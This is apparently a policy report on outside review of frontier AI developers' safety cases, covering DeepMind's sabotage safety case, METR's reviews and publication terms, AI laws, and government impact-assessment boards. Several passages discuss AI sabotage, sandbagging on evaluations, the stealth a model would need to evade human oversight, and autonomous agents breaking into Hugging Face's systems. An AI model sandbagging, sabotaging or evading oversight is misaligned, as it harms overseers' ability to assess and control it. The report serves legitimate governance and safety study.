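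To weigh a piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model lacks stealth. A model without stealth would fail a certain test 95% of the time, while one with stealth would fail it 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it lacks stealth rises to about 99%. But if the test is so unlike real work that a stealthy model would fail it 60% of the time, the chance rises only to about 86%.

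The reviewers expressed this judgement in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise worthwhile but did not find its results directly useful.

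The review doesn't establish how much Assurance 2.0 adds. Bloomfield helped write both the method and the review, and no second team reviewed the same safety case without the method. The team reports that many of its later findings were already evident when members first read the case separately, a week after studying the method. The next six weeks of structured review gave those doubts more detail and support, but an experienced reader might have raised many of them within days.

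### What the reviewers found

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also the tools and memory it would use, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google. Far more could go wrong if the model were used across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

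The reviewers then disputed the claim that harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

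The CrowdStrike example is strong, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. A saboteur could disguise a harmful change as a mistake, but would need to know which mistakes the checks would miss, and that may take some of the skill that DeepMind tested for. The examples refute DeepMind's claim as written, but they don't show how much stealth a saboteur needs.

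The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment:

- DeepMind relied too much on tests of behaviour. It had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the tests covered a narrow range of situations.
- DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. An AI can produce more work than people can check, and tired or hurried checkers may come to trust it.
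- DeepMind offered evidence only about the product. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about how a company develops and manages its systems.

The Arcadia team followed Leveson's advice for countering confirmation bias and set out to show that the system was unsafe. It also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm. One was that staff might gradually hand over so much work to AI that nobody understood the systems well enough to control them. DeepMind's argument doesn't cover this possibility because it requires neither stealth nor bad intentions. But the reviewers had read the safety case before they made the list, so they didn't test whether making the list first would have revealed more.

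### A research paper or a basis for deployment

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in any deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers acknowledged that they chose to apply the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, which was too strict if the document was meant only as research.

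Their summary lists nine gaps. About four would also be weaknesses in a research paper: the main claim was vague, the cited sources supported less than DeepMind said, the tests were weak evidence about actual use, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Another four matter mainly for deployment: the missing descriptions of the system and its surroundings, the limited hazard analysis, the departures from the required format, and the lack of any estimate of the remaining risk. The ninth was the unclear purpose.

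Perhaps half of the criticism comes from the choice of standard. It was reasonable to ask whether the argument could support a deployment, since DeepMind had cited it in a model card. But the missing documents don't prove that DeepMind was careless, because it may have them without having published them. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

### What happened afterwards

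Barrett and colleagues do not report any comments from DeepMind on their draft, and it is unclear whether the company has since replied or revised its safety case. The criticism did lead to a new version of the argument, which some of the reviewers wrote themselves. They were still using the 2025 version in August 2026, and adapted it in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI to write code for robots that work alongside people. They noted that frontier developers do not supply safety cases that such customers could build on.

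DeepMind's conclusion had also expired by the time the review appeared, eleven months after the safety case. DeepMind had limited the conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over the four months following the safety case. By then, a correction could have improved only DeepMind's next safety case.

### Timing, contact and cost

| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, while the tests could still change | Finished 11 months after publication |
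| Contact with the developer | Private data, a meeting and replies to advice | One clarification and a chance to comment on a draft |
| Scope | Changes feasible in 14 business days | Anything, including the basic argument |
| Deepest known change | New tests and analysis | None known |
| Reviewers' time | Several weeks, hours not published | About four person-months |

OpenAI's reviewers had more effect, and reviewing early probably helped, because new results could still go into the paper. But the cases also differed in that OpenAI invited its reviewers and asked them for changes it could make quickly, while the Arcadia team chose its own subject and questioned the whole approach. The team's demand for evidence about how DeepMind develops and manages its systems would not have met OpenAI's 14-day rule.

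DeepMind could have resolved some of the review's other objections in an afternoon, for example by defining severe harm or stating which employees would use the model. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

The time needed for a review need not be a great obstacle. Four person-months is about 80 working days, which six people working full time could complete in about 14 working days if no task had to wait for another. At an assumed $1,000 per person per day, the review would cost $80,000, less than a tenth of the $1 million or more that OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on computing alone.

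## Documents: the contracts, policies and laws that set the terms of review

In November 2026 METR could tell readers that Anthropic had cut most of its best evidence, because METR's terms gave it the right to disclose redactions. Under other terms, readers might not have learned of the cuts. Developers and reviewers settle most of these terms in private contracts. Developers make a few more promises in their own policies, and the law requires little advisory review.

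### Publication terms

The table compares five pieces of outside work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR took part in all of them.

| Work | Published | Developer's power over publication | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the gpt-oss tests | October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR removed a reference to an earlier draft |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | March 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
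| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | August 2026 | OpenAI could redact confidential information | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| Review of the August misalignment section | October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication | None reported |
| Assessment of research acceleration | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

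Anthropic made the heaviest redactions in the one review where METR had deep access and Anthropic had no reported veto. METR had seen far more private material than in the spring, so there was more to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's freedom, since a review based only on what the developer is about to publish will rarely need any.

OpenAI's change to the gpt-oss review was small, but it affected the kind of information outsiders need to tell how substantial a revision was. If a developer treats every draft as confidential, it can publish a reviewer's final opinion in full and still hide what the reviewer changed.

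In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of these talks seemed to have softened.

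Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

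These replies are compatible with much of what the sources described, because a company that can redact anything confidential, and can decide what counts as confidential, has considerable control over what is published without approving the full text. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, where they usually protect product plans, but in a safety review the confidential information may be the main evidence that a model is dangerous.

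On 14 October METR published terms for risk assessments. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessors be open about redactions and the limits of their access. The next day Anthropic announced its new arrangement, in which it gave up its veto over the embedded METR team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices but kept a right to redact.

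Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the redactions must fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. This is stricter than the rule for METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic explained that the November work had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The November redactions are therefore poor evidence of how the new terms will work.

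METR might still have lost most of that evidence under the new terms. Anthropic's announcement gives training and compute as examples of commercially sensitive information, and it is hard to explain why AI research is speeding up without discussing them. If the narrow categories include them, METR could lose the same passages again. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the list of categories.

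### What a reviewer can say about a redaction

A reviewer who can't publish the evidence may still be able to describe what is missing. Suppose a reviewer of Alder concludes that its filter is unsafe because a user can defeat it by splitting a request into two messages. The developer removes the description of this method so that criminals can't copy it. Unless the reviewer is allowed to say that her conclusion depends on a removed passage, readers will see an unsupported complaint and won't know that they have to trust her on this point.

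The reviewer may also need the right to dispute redactions. If the developer removes the number of failed tests as well, she can write that this second cut protects only the developer. Under Anthropic's second and third tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted content.

METR used similar rights in November and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. It had read both versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR also could not give its more detailed estimates of the acceleration because of the redactions.

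### Softening without a veto

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of a developer influencing a report without suppressing it. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps.

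OpenAI then commented on METR and Redwood's report. According to Reuters, the two organizations changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, and said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redactions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

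A reviewer can reasonably leave out a blunt sentence to keep a developer's cooperation. Suppose the sentence would make the developer 10 percentage points more likely to refuse the next investigation, and that investigation would be worth 20 times as much to the public as the sentence. Leaving it out gives up one unit of value to protect an expected two. But every reviewer can make this calculation about every sentence, and readers can't correct for the omissions unless someone discloses them.

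The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them. According to a reader's comment on METR's post, METR discloses in a footnote to the report that companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

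If a company can withdraw from a review without disclosure, it has almost a veto over the findings. It can leave before publication if it dislikes where the assessment is heading, and readers will not know that it took part. A simple contract term would prevent this by letting the reviewer announce the start of each review and, if the company withdraws, the date of withdrawal. Anthropic allowed the first of these announcements for METR's March 2026 review.

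### What reviewers may see

Anthropic's three tiers combine access with freedom to publish.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, redactions open to public challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second tier | METR |

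The METR team has desks, company hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

These exclusions affect some kinds of review more than others. A reviewer can probably check the pace of research without reading any customer's conversations, but she may have to rely on Anthropic's summaries of those conversations to check whether criminals are misusing a model. Legal privilege could matter most after an incident, when a company's lawyers are likely to be involved in the internal investigation.

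The companies' main worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026, and that others later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an outside organisation with deep access to several AI companies would still be an attractive target for spies.

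Two of the remedies under discussion could weaken the reviews. Reuters reports that companies might have their own employees observe embedded teams at work. An engineer who thinks a safety test was badly run will probably say less in front of a colleague from another department, which is presumably why METR wants private interviews. Companies might also stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but few organisations have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who has seen only one company cannot tell whether its practices are unusually poor.

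Anthropic has already adopted a precaution with fewer drawbacks. The six embedded METR employees work under binding confidentiality agreements and apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. These restrictions also mean the team cannot freely ask its own colleagues to check its reasoning.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The developer invited the reviewers or agreed to work with them in every case so far except the Arcadia team's review of Google DeepMind's safety case. This gives developers influence even if they never edit a report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

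The tiers may strengthen this incentive. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, and Anthropic will then consider whether to give SecureBio more access and freedom. Anthropic sensibly wants to confirm first that newer partners can keep secrets and have the resources for the work. But a reviewer hoping for a higher tier has reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic, and if Anthropic refuses, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was poor security or harsh conclusions. Written criteria for each tier would make the reason easier to see.

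Financial ties create a clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic's published criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria fairly well. It is funded by donations and secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one developer's goodwill would not bankrupt it. However, it does use free model access from the companies.

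Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, fits the criteria less well. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of the work, which covers model evaluations, simulated attacks and tests of safeguards. Clubic reports that the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

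A fund would break the financial link, but Anthropic could still choose a lenient evaluator. To prevent that, the fund or a regulator would also have to assign the evaluators, as in the experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because the company has close ties to the AI safety movement from which METR emerged. METR replies that it takes no money from the large developers. That addresses financial dependence, but friendships and shared beliefs can also influence a reviewer.

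Shared beliefs could make METR's staff too ready to trust people they know at Anthropic, or too ready to accept the company's warnings about how fast AI is advancing. METR's suggestion that Anthropic may have crossed its own early warning threshold is some evidence against the first bias but not the second. A reviewer from outside the movement, with the same data, could test for both. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, but a shared outlook is harder to declare than a financial interest.

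The need for skill also limits the choice of reviewers. Huo (2026) notes doubts about the state of the science as well as about independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If only a handful of groups can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, a rule that excludes everyone with ties to the industry or the safety movement may leave no qualified reviewers. Robin Bloomfield and his colleagues brought experience from other safety-critical fields to Google DeepMind's safety case, but they lacked the private data.

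### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks to spot dangers early, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that some important things will go unreviewed.

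The strength of this objection depends on how many documents contain evidence of a problem. Suppose the team can read one in twenty of the relevant documents, chosen at random. If 60 documents contain signs of a fault, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only two do, the chance is about 10%. Six people could probably discover that staff routinely skip a safety check, but might easily miss a single serious incident.

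Access can improve those odds because employees can point the team to the right documents, and the team's requests for data can lead the company to find problems, as with the fourth security incident. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was much more enthusiastic than Krell and hoped such access would become standard. Krell preferred the scheme to none, but regarded it as a pilot and thought the number of embedded staff should grow with the models' capabilities.

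A bank also cannot dismiss its examiners for findings it dislikes, because they work for a regulator. METR lacks this protection because Anthropic's scheme is voluntary, and more staff would not provide it.

### Anthropic's own policy

A contract governs a single review, while a company policy can commit the developer to future ones. METR's first reviews came before any such commitment. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it promised to write sabotage reports for future models that were clearly more capable, because it could no longer confidently rule out a dangerous level of autonomy without relying on subjective judgement.

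Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models. When Anthropic presented this version, it committed to having outsiders review the reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers would be experts in AI safety with reason to be candid and no major conflicts of interest. They would see a report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. Anthropic added that its models did not yet trigger this requirement, so the spring reviews were trials.

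Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes. Version 3.2, effective from 29 April, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the company's board.

This is the most important change to how reviewers are chosen in any of the three companies' policies. The trust can refuse a friendly firm proposed by managers, and it can ask for a review when managers would prefer none. A reviewer chosen this way also has an audience that has formal power over the company, which the theory of advisory review suggests should make her objections harder to ignore.

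The trust's influence is limited. It approves reviewers whom Anthropic selects, so its approval adds little if every candidate is sympathetic to Anthropic. Its power to request a review is also weaker than a veto over release. Outsiders would learn more about the arrangement if each review stated whether the trust had requested it and whether the trust had rejected any other candidates.

The wording of a policy may determine what a reviewer can criticise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described its threshold for automated research as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to either the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. Employees' claims that AI made them many times as productive are therefore only indirect evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold,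 whereas they would have been direct evidence under the productivity reading.

The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already 1.3 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, a further speed-up of 1.9 times would put the pace at about 2.5 times the older baseline, well past a doubling. A reviewer can dispute such a calculation only if the policy states which years to use as the baseline.

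Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it issued three updates in the three months after version 3.0. It publishes a comparison with the previous text each time, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Anthropic also reports expanding the channels through which employees can raise possible breaches, and it revised its rules against retaliation. Outside evaluators have asked for similar protection.

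### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves more to the company's discretion. OpenAI commits to having outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence before making a recommendation.

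That last provision describes advisory review almost exactly and places it early enough to affect a release. But the group can choose not to ask for an opinion, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish or answer one. Outsiders could not tell whether an expert had persuaded the group to delay a model or had been ignored.

In September 2026 OpenAI also set out principles for outside assessments. It wants developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing begins, and to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also wants assessors to control their findings and developers to protect sensitive information. Most of the disputes arise when a finding consists of sensitive information, and the principles don't resolve that case.

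Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is the only one of the three explicitly built around safety cases. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case for the planned release, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the model becomes generally available. The 2025 version extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. The reviewers can block a release, but they work for Google. The framework gives no external critic a comparable role, and the Arcadia team's review took place outside it.

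Of the three policies, Anthropic's is the strongest on who selects outside reviewers, OpenAI's provides for expert advice before release, and Google DeepMind's gives its internal reviewers the clearest power over the release decision. A policy that combined these features would have a body independent of management choose the outside reviewer, and would require the people who approve the release to read the reviewer's criticism first.

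### Advice, audit and disclosure

The law has to distinguish an audit, which checks compliance with a rule, from advisory review, although people often use "audit" for all outside scrutiny in public debate. A duty to disclose only requires the company to publish certain facts, not to undergo an audit or advisory review.

Anthropic's 2024 record shows how an audit differs from advice. The company reported that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days later than its policy allowed, which an auditor could have found by comparing dates. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. If the policy did not mention those techniques, an auditor might have passed the evaluations, but an advisory reviewer should still have objected. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had created much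 risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. Companies that sign its chapter on safety agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

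The code mainly concerns tests of the model. An evaluator could measure Alder's skill at break-ins without reading the argument that this skill is harmless. However, the results go to the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act also binds companies that refuse to sign.

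California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that none took part.

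The act may still give advisory criticism some legal weight. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a reviewer warned Alder's developer in writing that its claim of "no meaningful help" was false, and the developer published the claim unchanged, the developer might find it harder to prove good faith. The warning could matter even if the reviewer never published it, provided that the state's lawyers could obtain the letter.

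California also regulates developers' redactions. A company may remove trade secrets or information that would endanger security from the documents it publishes under the act, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The rule does not cover reviewers' reports, but extending it to them would give every reviewer something like the right METR had to negotiate for.

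New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. Both laws leave the developer to decide whether an outsider reviews its safety case.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026, commits the companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It is one page long and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep this promise by hiring a firm of its choice for a private compliance audit, or by hosting an embedded team that publishes freely. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

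A leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which thezvi discusses, would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. He thought it was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

### A duty to answer

Reuters describes in some detail what evaluators in each of Anthropic's tiers may see and publish, but mentions no obligation for Anthropic to respond to their findings. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These demands would also give evaluators more freedom to criticize, but would not require anyone to respond.

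An obligation to reply would take little staff time to meet. If Anthropic had spent half a working day on each of the 15 issues left in METR's second review of the Opus 4.6 report, one person could have prepared the replies for publication in about eight days. For each issue, the company could say that it had fixed it, say that it planned to fix it by a certain date, or disagree and explain why. It could reply privately on sensitive points and let METR report whether the answers were adequate.

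## Statistics: government boards that review impact assessments

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are too few to show how often a first draft fails or what usually happens next. Government boards have reviewed hundreds of impact assessments and publish figures on both. The officials who write these assessments normally have to submit their drafts for review, while most AI developers can choose whether to invite a reviewer.

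### What the boards can do

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015. The board gives each draft impact assessment one of three opinions. A positive opinion lets the proposal proceed, and a "positive with reservations" opinion lets it proceed once the department has made the changes the board asks for. After a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit the assessment. According to the Commission's *What it does*, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents may put an initiative forward after two negative opinions, and the commissioners then decide whether to go ahead.

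The board can therefore delay a proposal and make a senior politician take responsibility for overruling the board, but it cannot block the proposal permanently. It may question the evidence and reasoning, but not the political aims.

Four of the board's nine members come from outside the Commission, and the other five, including the chair, are Commission officials. All nine work on the board full time for three years and cannot serve a second term, so hope of reappointment cannot influence their reviews. The officials may still expect to work later with the people whose drafts they reject.

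The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes how the board reviews drafts. A department normally submits its draft four weeks before a meeting. Three working days before the meeting, it receives a checklist of weaknesses, which it may answer in writing. It then discusses the draft with the board for about an hour. The Commission keeps the board's opinion private until it adopts the proposal, then publishes it with the final assessment. No department can veto publication, but the public may never see the most influential opinions, those that lead the Commission to drop a proposal.

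The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, made up of experts from business and universities, rates impact assessments Green if they are fit for purpose and Red if they are not. It stresses that it comments on the evidence for a policy, not on the policy itself (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). Before giving a Red rating, it usually sends the department an initial review notice, which lists the faults and allows a second attempt. Ministers can proceed despite a Red rating, but their opponents in Parliament can then quote it.

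The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment reviews environmental reports on large plans and projects and publishes its advice. The authority in charge makes the decision and does not have to follow the advice.

### How often first drafts fail

The EU board's annual report gives these figures for impact assessments. The last column is the share of failed drafts that did not receive a second negative opinion.

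| Year | Drafts reviewed | Negative first opinion | Negative second opinion | No second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 | 25 (42%) | 2 | 92% |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 (43%) | 1 | 96% |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 (28%) | 1 | 95% |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 | 100% |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 1 | 95% |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 (37%) | 4 | 87% |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 (34%) | 0 | 100% |
| 2023 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 0 | Incomplete |

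Over the eight years, 165 of 434 drafts (38%) failed at first, and only nine failed twice. The share that passed on the second attempt may be slightly lower than the last column shows, because that column counts drafts that departments never resubmitted as avoiding a second failure. When the board compiled its figures for 2023, departments had not yet resubmitted all of that year's failed drafts.

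In 2023, 6 of the 50 drafts received a plain positive opinion, 23 passed with reservations, and the other 21 needed a second review. The failure rate was therefore 42% if failure means needing a second review, or 88% if it means that the board required any changes.

The British figures come from several publications whose periods overlap, so the rows below cannot be added together.

| Period | Assessments reviewed | Inadequate at first | Green after revision |
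|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Not given | 18% | Not given |
| Late 2020 to September 2022 | 104 | 24 (23%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Late 2020 to May 2024 | Not given | 35 | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| 2023–24 | Not given | 41% | Not given |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 122 | 30% | About 31 of 37 (84%) |

The second row covers final-stage assessments and comes from the Regulatory Policy Committee (2022). The third comes from the committee's *RPC provides greater transparency on government impact assessments* (2024), and the two single-year figures come from its *RPC publishes Corporate Report for 2023-24* (2024). The last row is based on *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), which reports that 70% of assessments were Green at first and 95% in the end.

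In both systems, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of first drafts were inadequate in most years, and about four-fifths or more of those passed later. Sweden's figures are worse. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) found only 41% of assessments acceptable. The council hopes to raise this share by seeing assessments earlier and by asking departments to send deficient ones back for another review.

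### What a pass means

According to the *RPC Corporate Report 2023*, Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee used to base its Green rating on only two parts of an impact assessment, the estimate of the yearly cost to business and the analysis of effects on small firms. The committee also graded other parts, including the rationale for the policy and the cost-benefit analysis, but a department could do very badly on these and still get a Green.

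In 2023–24, 59% of assessments were fit for purpose at first submission, and 72% had at least one part that the committee graded weak or very weak. Those shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of assessments must have passed at first submission despite a weak part.

More recent notices have often concerned the rationale and the choice of options. If such faults now lead to a Red rating, the committee is applying a different test from the one it used in 2020, and the drop in the first-time pass rate from 82% to 70% exaggerates any decline in quality. But the committee's *RPC examines how the quality of government analysis has changed over time* (2025) also reports declines in the separate grades between the period before April 2022 and the period since April 2024. The share of assessments with a good or satisfactory cost-benefit analysis fell from 90% to 76%, and the share with a good or satisfactory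 rationale and options fell from 84% to 71%. Only monitoring and evaluation plans improved, from 63% to 71%.

This fits poorly with the theory that authors take more care because they expect a review. British departments' first drafts got worse despite years of practice with the same committee. In Brussels the failure rate was 42% in both 2016 and 2023, and the board kept finding the same weaknesses. But authors might have done even worse without a review, and the EU added requirements in 2021, which may have made it harder to pass. Departments may also have learned that a failed first draft has few consequences, in which case the review partly replaces their own checking.

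### Whether revision makes the assessments better

The EU board scores 13 parts of each draft from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (very good). In 2023 first drafts averaged 2.72, between weak and acceptable. Drafts with a negative opinion averaged 2.31, those with reservations 2.88, and those with a positive opinion 3.50.

The negative drafts were easy enough to read, averaging 3.10 for clarity. They scored lowest on the policy options and their likely effects, averaging 1.90 on each. The board complained that some departments designed the options to support the one they already preferred. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, adds that politicians have often chosen the preferred option before the assessment begins. In those cases, officials can't fix the problem by analysing the options more carefully.

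The average assessment had reached an acceptable level by the time the Commission's departments consulted one another on the final proposals. The board found the largest gains between the first and second submissions of drafts that had received a negative opinion. It published these gains only as a chart, without exact scores.

The board concludes that this confirms its "key role", and the UK committee draws a similar conclusion from its own pass rates. But each body is measuring its own effect. A department that makes the changes the board requested will probably get a better score from the board, even if the document needed other changes more.

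Part of the gain could also be regression to the mean. Suppose all 50 drafts in 2023 were equally good, and their scores differed only because the scoring was imprecise. The average score of the 21 drafts with negative opinions would then have risen from 2.31 to about 2.72 at a second scoring, even without revisions. The drafts surely did differ in quality, and the board named specific faults, so this can't be the whole explanation. The board could remove this effect by having outside experts score first and second drafts in random order, without telling them which is which.

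The European Parliament's research service provides a partial check, because it scores the published assessments itself. EPRS (2025) gave 143 of them an average score of 3.5, which it calls satisfactory. The yearly average rose from 3.4 in 2022 to 3.8 in 2023, while the share of first drafts that the board failed rose from 34% to 42%. A stricter board may have led to better final documents in 2023. However, the board failed 46% of first drafts in 2020, and that year's published assessments averaged only 3.3. The service did not score the first drafts, so its figures don't measure how much any document improved.

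In *Meet the critics*, Senninger and Blom-Hansen (2021) provide the most independent evidence that departments respond to the board. They applied machine learning and statistical text analysis to 673 of the board's opinions and compared almost 100 draft proposals with the final versions. They concluded that the board is an active watchdog and that departments take it seriously.

Measuring how much an impact assessment's text changes after review has an advantage over pass rates, because the measure does not depend on the board's own judgement. It is less suited to judging whether the changes were improvements, since adding ten pages of loosely relevant data changes more text than correcting a decimal point in the main cost estimate.

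### Early advice

A British comparison suggests that reviewing drafts early helps. The committee reviewed some assessments both before public consultation and at the final stage, and others only at the final stage. In *Scrutiny of government impact assessments* (2021), it reported that every assessment with an earlier review had a good or satisfactory rationale and options at the final stage, compared with 68% of the others.

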